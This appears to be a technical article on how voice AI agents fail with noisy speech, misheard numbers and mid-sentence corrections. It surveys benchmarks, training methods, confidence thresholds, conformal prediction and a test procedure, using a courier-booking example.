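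The cascade also searched for Rome, although it had waited for the speaker to finish. According to Lin and colleagues, Whisper had finalised the transcript before the correction arrived, so GPT-4o never received the correction. Ultravox started slightly early but still used the right values. An agent can therefore search early without error if it repeats the search when a detail changes. If it makes a booking early, it may be too late to change the details.

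A voice agent can be fast without acting early, though speed is the usual argument for doing so. On a three-part request without corrections, Gemini Live 3.1 made its first tool call 2.4 seconds after the speaker had stopped, yet finished in 3.9 seconds, compared with 9.2 for GPT-Realtime. Neither made any errors.

The self-correction scores come from few recordings. All six scores are consistent with a set of 17, of which GPT-Realtime would have handled ten correctly (59%) and the cascade three (18%). GPT-Realtime did about as well on self-corrections as on everything else, and slightly worse on sentences with long pauses (56%). For that system, task difficulty seems to matter more than self-corrections.

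Gemini Live 3.1 also said nothing in 22 of the 100 recordings, though it called tools in 86% of those cases. A caller who heard nothing might well repeat an order that the agent had already placed.

### Which failures come from unfamiliar input

Errors caused by an accent or noise are the clearest candidates for failures on off-distribution input. Developers of the commercial models don't publish their training data, so the evidence is indirect. The same model does worse when only the voice or background changes. But unfamiliar sound can't account for all misheard words, since mishearing was the first critical error in 10 of the 43 failures with clean speech. Names are difficult even on a good line, because the rest of the sentence gives no clue to the next letter.

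When a caller says "hold on a second" to someone else and the agent replies, the error is closer to false resemblance. The words are common and the agent may hear them perfectly, but they need a different response than if the caller had said them to the agent. A system's method of detecting turns can make this error almost certain. Bogavelli and colleagues note that OpenAI's software, by default, ends a turn when it detects a period of silence. Such a rule doesn't depend on whom the caller was addressing, so a remark to someone else would trigger it even on a line without background noise.

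Keeping an outdated destination and reporting a change that never happened are mainly design faults, and a developer can find both by testing with clean speech. They aren't entirely separate from problems with unfamiliar or noisy input, though. Speech models trained on synthesised dialogues may have heard few mid-sentence corrections, and in *EVA-Bench* background noise made agents worse at timing their replies, including the speech models whose accuracy hardly changed.

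### Voice models of late 2026

Voice models have improved quickly since these tests. *𝜏-voice*, an update from Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports a best score of 67%, achieved by an April 2026 version of Grok that reasons before it answers. According to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, the testing company Artificial Analysis measured only 52.1% for the same model. A difference of a few points between published scores therefore means little.

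The next table comes from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. Google released both Gemini 3.8 models on September 15, 2026 (Blake, 2026, *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI*). Grok Voice 3.0 followed in October and also handles customer support for Starlink (GadgetBond, 2026, *xAI launches Grok Voice 3.0 with faster real-time AI conversations*). In the last column, the callers have everyday tasks, such as booking a dental check-up or ordering two pizzas.

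| Model | *τ-Voice* tasks completed | Everyday tasks completed with human callers |
|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1 | 82.8% | 93.0% |
| Gemini 4 Live | 75.0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-Live-1 Astra | 74.5% | 88.3% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | 68.6% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1% | 94.6% |

Gemini 3.8 Live completed nearly all of the everyday tasks with real callers but less than a third of the simulated customer-service calls in *τ-Voice*. It evidently recognizes ordinary speech well enough to make a booking, so its low score on the simulated calls is probably due more to long tasks and company rules than to speech recognition errors. The version that reasons for longer scored more than twice as high on *τ-Voice*.

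These scores aren't directly comparable with the 26% to 38% in the original study. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes a second version of *τ-Voice* with fewer tasks and a different simulated caller, and warns against comparing the two versions. The leaderboard may mix them, since its score for the older GPT-Realtime-2 is still the 39.8% reported before GPT-Live-1 appeared. The new version also uses only two caller voices, so a high score is weak evidence that a model handles other accents well.

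Artificial Analysis has a separate test for misheard details, in which the agent phones a customer to collect one missing item, such as a name, a code or a medication. The agent passes only if it records the item correctly on an ordinary line, again with heavy line noise, and again with heavy distortion of the speech.

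## Making a spoken agent more robust

The courier's assistant that mistakes "fifteen" for "fifty" would fail a test like that one. Its developer can change its training data, how it turns sound into words, and when it asks the caller a question. Most of these changes have a drawback, often worse performance on calls that the assistant used to handle well.

### Training on worse audio

Developers seldom have enough recordings of bad phone lines, so they degrade clean ones. For a recording of "send a package to fifteen Oak Street", the steps are:

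1. Combine the recording with a room impulse response, which describes how a single click echoes in a particular room.
2. Add background noise at a chosen level.
3. Apply telephone compression, and perhaps blank out short fragments to imitate a poor connection.
4. Keep the original transcript as the correct answer.

For the second step, the noisy recording is

$$y(t)=s(t)+g\,x(t),\qquad g=\frac{\text{RMS}(s)}{\text{RMS}(x)}\,10^{-\text{SNR}/20},$$

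where $s$ is the speech, $x$ is the noise, RMS measures average loudness, and SNR is the desired signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. If speech and noise start out equally loud and the target is 10 decibels, $g$ is about 0.32. Changing the speed or pitch of a recording adds some variety in voices as well, though it can't produce a new accent.

The kind of noise matters. Patel, Behera and Sharma (2026), in *NOPE-HYPE*, trained the speech models Whisper and SeamlessM4T on 50 hours of English speech with Hindi translations, then repeated the training with different sounds mixed in. The table gives word error rates, which are high partly because a good translation can use different words from the reference translation.

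| Added to the training speech | SeamlessM4T | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.2% | 57.2% |
| Steady hiss (Gaussian noise) | 44.7% | 62.7% |
| Deeper hiss (pink noise) | 43.1% | 57.0% |
| Recordings of 12 real environments | 42.9% | 55.6% |
| Simulated versions of real environments | 42.2% | 55.5% |

Training with realistic noise improved results by 0.3 to 1.7 points, while training with a plain hiss left Whisper 5.5 points worse than training with no added noise. In separate tests on SeamlessM4T, training with background chatter lowered the error rate on noisy speech from 46.4% to 45.0%, but training with room echo raised it from 45.9% to 48.0%. Patel and colleagues suspect that the echoes in training didn't match those in the test. Simulated echoes can give results close to those with real ones, though. In *FFASR*, a 2026 benchmark of distant speech, error rates with simulated and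 measured echoes from the same office differed by 1.7 points on average, but by up to 12.7 points for the least robust recognisers.

Real calls are still the best training material if the developer has them. *SimClass* (2025) found that simulated classroom noise was more useful than generic babble for recognising classroom speech, but that real classroom recordings worked better than both.

Training on recordings damaged in several ways at once brings larger gains. In *Mega-ASR*, Xie, Pang and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3-ASR, a 1.7-billion-parameter speech recogniser, on 2.4 million clips. The clips mixed up to five of seven effects, including distance, echo and dropped fragments, in 54 plausible combinations. The average word error rate on three sets of difficult recordings fell from 7.93% to 6.70%. Where the noise was as loud as the speech, it fell from 24.0% to 19.8%.

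The new model was somewhat less accurate on easier speech. The error rate rose from 1.62% to 1.78% on clearly read English and from 6.25% to 7.44% on parliamentary speeches. Xie and colleagues recovered almost all of the lost accuracy by adding a small classifier that sends clean recordings to the original model and degraded ones to the new model, but this extra component can itself misclassify a call.

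Training on damaged audio can also make a recogniser guess. If noise completely hides "fifteen" but the transcript still contains it, the recogniser learns to write a house number without audible evidence for it. Xie and colleagues discarded clips with an error rate above 70% because such clips made training unstable. This filter still keeps clips in which only the number is inaudible. For an agent that can ask a question, a marker for "inaudible" might be a better training target than the right number.

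### Simulated recognition errors

A developer can also leave the recogniser alone and prepare the rest of the assistant for its mistakes. The intent classifier and the component that fills in the address usually learn from correct text, but in use they receive transcripts. Wang, Fazel-zarandi and colleagues (2020), in *Data Augmentation for Training Dialog Models Robust to Speech Recognition Errors*, describe an early method from Amazon's Alexa team:

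1. Align a collection of recognisers' transcripts with what people really said.
2. Count how often each word or short phrase became each other one, including itself.
3. Go through the assistant's training sentences and replace phrases at random, in proportion to those counts.
4. Train on the original and the altered sentences, with the same labels.

A developer can adjust the overall error rate without making every word equally easy to mishear. Wang and colleagues' formula multiplies each word's chance of being recognised correctly by the same factor. Raising the overall error rate from 20% to 30%, for example, requires a factor of $0.7/0.8=0.875$. If the recogniser misheard "fifteen" 40% of the time, the error rate for that word would rise to $1-0.6\times0.875=47.5\%$, while a word with a 4% error rate would go to 16%.

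Wang and colleagues tested this on restaurant enquiries whose transcripts had a word error rate of 28%. The task was to label what each caller was doing, such as asking for a kind of food.

| Classifier | Trained on correct text | Simulated errors added |
|---|---|---|
| Built on BERT | 80.8% | 81.1% |
| Small network | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| Built on BERT, with 1% of the training data | 43.7% | 64.9% |

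The method hardly helped when the agent had both a large pretrained encoder and plenty of data, but it helped considerably when either was missing. Many of the remaining errors could not be fixed. One transcript had "the address" where the user said "Danish", and another had "would like Italian food" where the user said "no Italian food".

Later methods choose replacements by sound instead of counting past mistakes. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *PiDA*, represent each Vietnamese syllable by a vector that reflects its pronunciation. They replace a syllable $s_i$ with one of its five nearest neighbours $s_j$, with probability

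$$P(s_j\mid s_i)=\frac{e^{\text{sim}(s_i,s_j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\text{sim}(s_i,s_k)/\tau}},$$

where sim is the similarity of the two vectors and $\tau$ sets how strongly to favour the closest sounds. If "fifteen" had only the neighbours "fifty" (similarity 0.9) and "sixteen" (0.7), a $\tau$ of 0.5 would choose "fifty" 60% of the time and a $\tau$ of 0.1 would choose it 88% of the time.

They tested the method on translation from Vietnamese to English, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Training on a mixture of correct and altered text raised the score on a recogniser's transcripts from 26.3 to 28.3 and the score on correct text from 33.0 to 33.7. Training only on real faulty transcripts gave 28.1 on the transcripts but lowered the score on correct text to 32.0. Replacing syllables without regard to sound gave 27.5 on the transcripts,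 so more than half of the gain didn't depend on phonetics.

Alternatively, a synthesiser can read the training sentences aloud and a recogniser can transcribe the result. This method needs no table of confusions, but synthetic speech is often too clear to produce useful mistakes. Lee, Im and colleagues (2024), in *Keyword-Aware ASR Error Augmentation for Robust Dialogue State Tracking*, compared it with using a language model to imitate recognition errors. They showed the model real errors in similar-sounding sentences, then prompted it to corrupt the highlighted keywords. They tested on the spoken booking dialogues from DSTC11, which contain new place names, using a fairly inaccurate recogniser.

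| Training data added | Names recorded correctly | Names altered in the added data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | |
| Synthesiser and recogniser loop | 46.3% | 39% |
| Translation into another language and back | 49.2% | 73% |
| Language model, whole sentence | 50.7% | 69% |
| Language model, whole sentence and highlighted words | 51.1% | 95% |

Translating sentences back and forth, which changes their wording but does not imitate mishearing, accounts for almost two thirds of the best method's gain. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from varied text, which also stops a tracker from memorising names. Highlighting the important words added only 0.4 points here. On noisy audio, it reduced the number of wrong values from 5,907 to 5,726 but increased the number of values that nobody had mentioned from 1,899 to 2,000. A courier's assistant trained this way might add a pickup time that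 the caller never gave.

### Why simulated errors must match the recogniser

The same transcript can call for different amounts of doubt, depending on which recogniser wrote it. Suppose that callers say "fifteen" and "fifty" equally often, and that two recognisers always get "fifty" right. Recogniser A writes "fifty" for 5% of the fifteens, and recogniser B for 25% of them. When the transcript contains "fifty", the probability that the caller said "fifteen" is

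$$\frac{0.05}{1+0.05}\approx 5\%\quad\text{for A},\qquad \frac{0.25}{1+0.25}=20\%\quad\text{for B}.$$

An assistant trained on A's errors but run on B's transcripts would be 95% sure of an address that is right only 80% of the time. Perfectly matched training can teach the assistant how much to doubt the number, but not to correct this "fifty" to "fifteen", because nothing else in the sentence distinguishes them.

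In Wang and colleagues' test, errors from a different collection of transcripts raised the BERT classifier's accuracy from 80.8% to 81.1%, while errors from the test's own system and subject raised it to 82.9%. The two sets of errors differed in the topic of conversation as well as the recogniser. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2024) made a closer comparison in *Interventional Speech Noise Injection for ASR Generalizable Spoken Language Understanding*. Their classifiers used transcripts of very noisy or clean speech to decide whether a sentence answers a question.

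| Errors in the training text | Very noisy speech | Clean speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 90.0% |
| Imitating a different recogniser | 71.0% | 86.0% |
| Imitating the recogniser used in the test | 74.0% | 88.7% |
| Similar sounds for randomly chosen words | 76.9% | 86.0% |

Training the classifier on errors that imitated the wrong recogniser gained less than a point on noisy speech and lost four on clean speech. The last row shows Jung and colleagues' own method, which is meant for developers who don't know which recogniser they will use. It picks words to damage whether or not the recogniser that supplied its examples misrecognised them, so the classifier trains on a wider range of mistakes.

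The loss of accuracy on clean speech can be much larger. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, all of the methods with simulated errors lowered it from 78.6% to 60.7%. On very noisy speech they scored between 46% and 57%, when guessing would give about 50%, so there was little benefit to offset the loss. A developer should therefore generate errors from the deployed recogniser, keep the correct sentences in the training data, and repeat the process when the recogniser changes.

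### Passing on more than one transcript

A recogniser usually considers several transcripts and outputs only the most probable one. If it gave "fifty" 55% and "fifteen" 45%, the rest of the assistant never learns that the choice was close. Everson, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards ASR Robust Spoken Language Understanding Through In-Context Learning*, pass the alternatives on to a language model as ordinary text. The steps are:

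1. Line up the recogniser's candidate transcripts word by word, with a probability for each alternative.
2. Drop alternatives below 30%.
3. Write the rest with a separator, as in "send a package to fifty|fifteen Oak Street".
4. Explain the separator in the prompt.

The gains were small, and only the largest model benefited. On 809 air-travel requests, GPT-3.5 named the intent correctly 85.0% of the time, up from 84.6%, or about three more requests. With perfect transcripts, it reached 88.1%. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 66.8% to 64.3%. On questions about a text, the alternatives raised GPT-3.5's share of exactly right answers from 43.0% to 44.7% when the prompt contained a worked example, but made it slightly worse without one.

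Showing the model the recogniser's alternative words can correct an error or introduce one. The recogniser heard "when was his article published" as "one was his article published", and seeing "one|when" let the model answer correctly. For "what do these teachers not do", the most probable transcript was already right, but the version with alternatives read "what do these teachers knocked to due", and the model answered "knock". The alternatives did more harm than good when the recogniser got more than about 70% of the words wrong.

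GPT-3.5 received the alternatives without their probabilities, which were used only to filter the list. A 30% cut-off is also too high for a courier order. If "fifty" has a probability of 75% and "fifteen" has 25%, the assistant would receive only "fifty" and have no reason to ask. The developer could keep the probabilities for the house number and use them to decide whether the assistant should check it, even if the language model works from a single transcript.

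### Expecting certain names

The assistant often has information about what a caller is likely to say, such as their saved addresses. Contextual biasing gives the recogniser a list of words the caller is likely to say. One method tested in *How to Recognize New Words* (Huber and Waibel, 2026) uses a small network to turn each listed word into a vector. The decoder compares these vectors with its own state and can then output a whole listed word in one step, as if it belonged to the normal vocabulary. For speech models that accept text, the list can go in the prompt instead.

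The table gives error rates for rare words in clearly read English. For the middle column, the list contained only the rare words in the recording, and for the last column it also contained 250 others.

| System | No list | Right words only | Right words and 250 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper with added vocabulary | 23.3% | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni, list in prompt | 11.7% | 1.1% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-ASR, list in prompt | 17.2% | 6.2% | 11.0% |
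| VibeVoice-ASR, list in prompt | 22.5% | 3.0% | 9.9% |

These are by far the largest gains of any method here, but the lists came from the correct transcripts, and a real assistant doesn't know in advance which names the caller will use. When Whisper's list held 250 words that the speakers hadn't used, its error rate rose from 23.3% to 25.7% on rare words and from 2.6% to 3.2% on all other words. In many of the extra errors, Whisper transcribed a listed word that nobody had said. On YouTube recordings, a list of 250 irrelevant words nearly doubled Qwen3-ASR's error rate on rare words, from 24.5% to 48.3%.

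Huber and Waibel reduced the problem for the models that read the list in a prompt by first having Qwen3-Omni check whether each listed word occurred in the recording. With 250 irrelevant words on the list, this cut VibeVoice-ASR's error rate from 9.9% to 3.7%. But it takes one check per word per recording, which would be slow in a live call. *LOGIC* (2026), which adjusts the decoder's scores directly, reports a more modest gain of 9% fewer errors in names, with a 0.3% rise in false alarms.

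House numbers aren't rare words, so these figures don't apply to "fifteen". If the customer's address book contains 15 Oak Street, biasing towards it would correct the misheard order. It would also make the agent more likely to record 15 when the customer is ordering for the neighbours at number 50. A booking assistant recorded Cambridge because of the same preference for the familiar, but here the developer added it deliberately.

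### Correcting the transcript

A language model can also choose between candidate transcripts, or rewrite the one it gets. For two candidates $a$ and $b$, a common rule adds the recogniser's log-odds to those of the language model:

$$\log\frac{P_{\text{rec}}(a)}{P_{\text{rec}}(b)}+\lambda\log\frac{P_{\text{LM}}(a)}{P_{\text{LM}}(b)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the language model, and a positive total favours $a$.

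Suppose that a caller lives on Oat Street. The recogniser gives "Oat" 60% and "Oak" 40%, but "Oak Street" is 100 times as common in text. The recogniser contributes $\log 1.5\approx0.41$ in favour of "Oat", and the language model contributes $\log 100\approx4.61$ in favour of "Oak", multiplied by its weight $\lambda$. Any $\lambda$ above 0.09 therefore makes the system choose "Oak". At $\lambda=0.3$, the total is −0.98, which corresponds to a 73% probability for "Oak". Later steps are unlikely to catch the error, because "Oak Street" is a real street name in a sensible sentence.

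*Cached LLM Probability Retrieval for Speech Recognition* (2026) rescored candidate transcripts with stored probabilities from a language model and improved the results in 28 of 39 settings, across six families of recognisers. It stores the probabilities because running a language model on every candidate during a call adds delay. Rescoring can improve the average result and still get some street names wrong, because changing "Oat" to "Oak" would be right for most callers but not for those who said "Oat".

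Speech models that don't use a transcript can make the same substitution. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) compared one such model with a speech recogniser feeding a language model, using noisy commands. The speech model often found the right meaning where the recogniser's transcript was badly wrong. But when a user asked for rap, the speech model correctly identified a request to play music, then filled in "rock". The recogniser transcribed that request correctly, and the language model interpreted it correctly.

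A corrector must be trained to leave correct text alone. *AgenticASR* (2026) trains one on errors simulated by a language model, but 8% of the training material is "pass-through" cases, which presumably need little or no change. This resembles training Whisper on both silence and spoken stock phrases. A simpler safeguard for the courier is to let the corrector change only ordinary words, and to ask the caller about names and numbers.

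### Isolating the caller's voice

If the caller gives one number and somebody nearby says "fifty", the recogniser may identify both correctly and still record the wrong one. Target speaker extraction is meant to prevent this by using a short sample of the caller's voice, perhaps from the beginning of the call. A network compares the incoming sound with that sample and suppresses everything that doesn't match. Ivry and colleagues suggest testing the agent with extraction on and off to measure the change in completed orders and the added delay, but they give no figure for the gain.

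The result may be mixed. *Revealing the Role of Audio Channels in ASR Performance Degradation* (2025) notes that methods for cleaning up speech are widely known to leave artefacts that can make recognition worse. Extraction also wouldn't help with remarks the caller makes to someone else.

Another option is to keep both voices and train the agent to tell them apart. In *Still Between Us?* (2026), one person asks the agent to make a sentence more formal, and another says, "No, make it sound more casual instead." The combined transcript could come from one person who changed their mind, so the agent has to use the voices to respond correctly. These recordings are acoustic hard negatives, much like the near-miss phrases for wake words.

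### When to act and when to ask

Even after all of these changes, the assistant will sometimes be unsure. Suppose that a wrong order costs 20, in whatever units the company uses, and that a question costs 1 and always settles the matter. If $p$ is the probability that the address is right, placing the order has an expected cost of $20(1-p)$. The assistant should act without asking if

$$20(1-p)<1,\qquad\text{that is, if}\quad p>0.95.$$

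The assistant should act without asking when its confidence is above one minus the ratio of the penalty for a question to the penalty for an error. If a question has a penalty of 1 and a wrong order has a penalty of 4, the threshold is 75%.

The rule depends on $p$ being accurate. If the assistant reports 97% confidence and is right 97% of the time, acting costs 0.6 per order, which is less than asking. If it is right only 80% of the time, acting costs 4 per order, four times as much as asking. The confidence score is 97% in both cases, so the assistant can't use it to tell them apart.

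A good average doesn't rule this out. The invented figures below are for 1,000 orders, all with a stated confidence of 97%.

| Line | Orders | Wrong addresses | Cost of acting | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 900 | 10 | 200 | 900 |
| Noisy | 100 | 20 | 400 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 30 | 600 | 1,000 |

The assistant is right only 80% of the time on noisy lines, but its confidence looks perfectly calibrated because it is right 97% of the time overall. Acting on every order costs 600, while acting on quiet lines and asking on noisy ones costs 300. The developer has to check confidence against outcomes separately for quiet and noisy calls to find this problem, and the assistant needs a measure of noise during the call so that it can ask when the line is noisy.

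Confidence in a whole task is harder to obtain than confidence in a word. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) describes two ways to get it from a language model that reviews a customer-service conversation. The model can answer TRUE or FALSE when asked whether the agent succeeded, and the probability of TRUE is the confidence. It can also state its confidence as a number. An assistant that uses either score to decide whether to check with the caller needs the score before it places the order, and must also compare it with the outcomes of past calls.

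Some orders will still be wrong after the caller replies. If their share is $e$, asking costs $1+20e$, and the threshold becomes $0.95-e$. With $e=5\%$ the threshold drops to 90%, so the assistant should ask less often, because asking is less likely to prevent a mistake. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that telecom callers' phone numbers were often misrecognised even when given in the requested format. In such cases the assistant should hand the call to a person or send a text message instead of asking a third time.

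The wording of the question affects $e$. If the agent asks the caller to repeat the whole request, the recogniser could mishear any word in it. Ivry and colleagues suggest asking "What is the street number?" instead, but the caller will probably say "fifteen" again on the same noisy line. If the agent asks "Is that one five or five zero?", the two likely answers sound much less alike than "fifteen" and "fifty".

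Frequent questions also lengthen calls. *TRACER* (2026) describes a system that steps in when its estimated risk of failure passes a threshold, and calculates the relative increase in length as the share of conversations with an intervention divided by their mean number of turns. If the courier's assistant asked one question in 30% of calls and a call normally had six turns, calls would become 5% longer on average.

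### Choosing the options to offer

Conformal prediction is a way to turn confidence scores into a short list that contains the right answer with a chosen probability. For the courier, it could work as follows:

1. Collect 99 past calls in which the correct house number is known.
2. For each call, calculate one minus the probability that the assistant gave to the correct number. A high score means that the assistant thought the truth unlikely.
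3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 95th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. On a new call, keep every number whose score is at most 0.85, which means every number with a probability of at least 15%.

If the assistant gives "fifteen" a probability of 60%, "fifty" 34% and "sixteen" 6%, the list contains "fifteen" and "fifty", and the assistant offers the user those two. If the list were longer, an open question would be better.

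The list contains the correct number at least 95% of the time because the new call's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no higher than the 95th-lowest old score. In general, for $n$ past calls and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the cut-off is the $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th lowest past score. This holds even if the assistant's probabilities aren't calibrated. An overconfident assistant gets a higher cut-off and longer lists.

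The guarantee requires the new call to come from the same mixture of calls as the old ones (the calls must be exchangeable). If all 99 were on quiet lines and the new caller is beside a road, the correct number may often have a probability below 15%. If that happens in 20% of noisy calls, the list contains the correct number only 80% of the time for those calls, and the procedure gives no warning. A separate cut-off for noisy calls helps, but only with kinds of noise for which the developer has collected examples. The guarantee is also useless if the recogniser never proposed the correct number, unless the developer gives such calls the highest possible score.

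Even without a shift, the agent shouldn't place the order just because the list contains only one number. The 95% is an average over all calls. Suppose 500 of 1,000 calls produce a single number, and all 50 permitted misses are among them. Those single numbers are then right only 90% of the time, below the 95% needed to act. The developer can use the list to word a question, but should decide whether the agent asks it based on the measured accuracy of similar calls.

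### Testing whether a change helps

A lower word error rate or a better threshold matters only if more packages reach the right address. Ivry and colleagues propose a procedure called TRACE to measure this, in which the same agent attempts the same task with an original recording and with a damaged copy. The letters stand for its five steps:

1. **Task.** Define success and the forbidden actions. Here, success is exactly one order for 15 Oak Street, and the agent must not place a wrong order or guess the number.
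2. **Recording.** Choose the caller's speech and mark where "fifteen" starts and ends.
3. **Acoustics.** Make a copy in which silence replaces "fifteen", and check that nothing else reveals the number.
4. **Comparison.** Run the agent on both versions, each time in a fresh conversation with the same settings and the same rules for how the caller replies.
5. **Effects.** Score the result, any forbidden actions, any recovery, and the extra effort for the caller.

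The right behaviour is clearer with silence than with noise. The agent may still be able to hear a noisy "fifteen", but after step three it has to ask. Ivry and colleagues illustrate the scoring with ten hypothetical recordings.

| Outcome | Original | "Fifteen" removed |
|---|---|---|
| Orders correctly without asking | 9 | 0 |
| Orders wrongly, then replaces the order when corrected | 1 | 0 |
| Asks, gets the number, orders correctly | 0 | 6 |
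| Asks, but the caller gives up | 0 | 2 |
| Guesses fifteen without asking | 0 | 2 |
| Correct order in place at the end | 100% | 80% |
| Task success | 90% | 60% |
| Extra turns for the caller, on average | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Task success excludes the order that the agent had to replace and the two lucky guesses. A test that checked only the final database would count all three as successes, although the same guessing would send other packages to the wrong address. In two of the four failures without the number, the caller gave up after a reasonable question. The agent behaved correctly in those calls, so a developer trying to improve it should look at the guesses first.

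The fall from 90% to 60% illustrates the calculation and was not measured. Ivry and colleagues have yet to test TRACE empirically across agents, tasks and acoustic conditions, which they name as the next step. Even if the ten recordings were real, a drop from nine successes to six could easily be due to chance. The example also makes the agent's task easier in one respect, because the caller's replies have no added noise. On a real call, the answer to "What is the street number?" would come over the same bad line.

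*τ-Elicitation* (2026), a test of how voice agents collect single details, covers part of that gap. Like Artificial Analysis' test for misheard details, it repeats each task with heavy noise, and it adds a version with interruptions and restarts. It also scores the first value the agent recorded and logs every request to spell something and every read-back. For the courier's assistant, those records would distinguish hearing "fifteen" correctly more often from correcting "fifty" before the package leaves.
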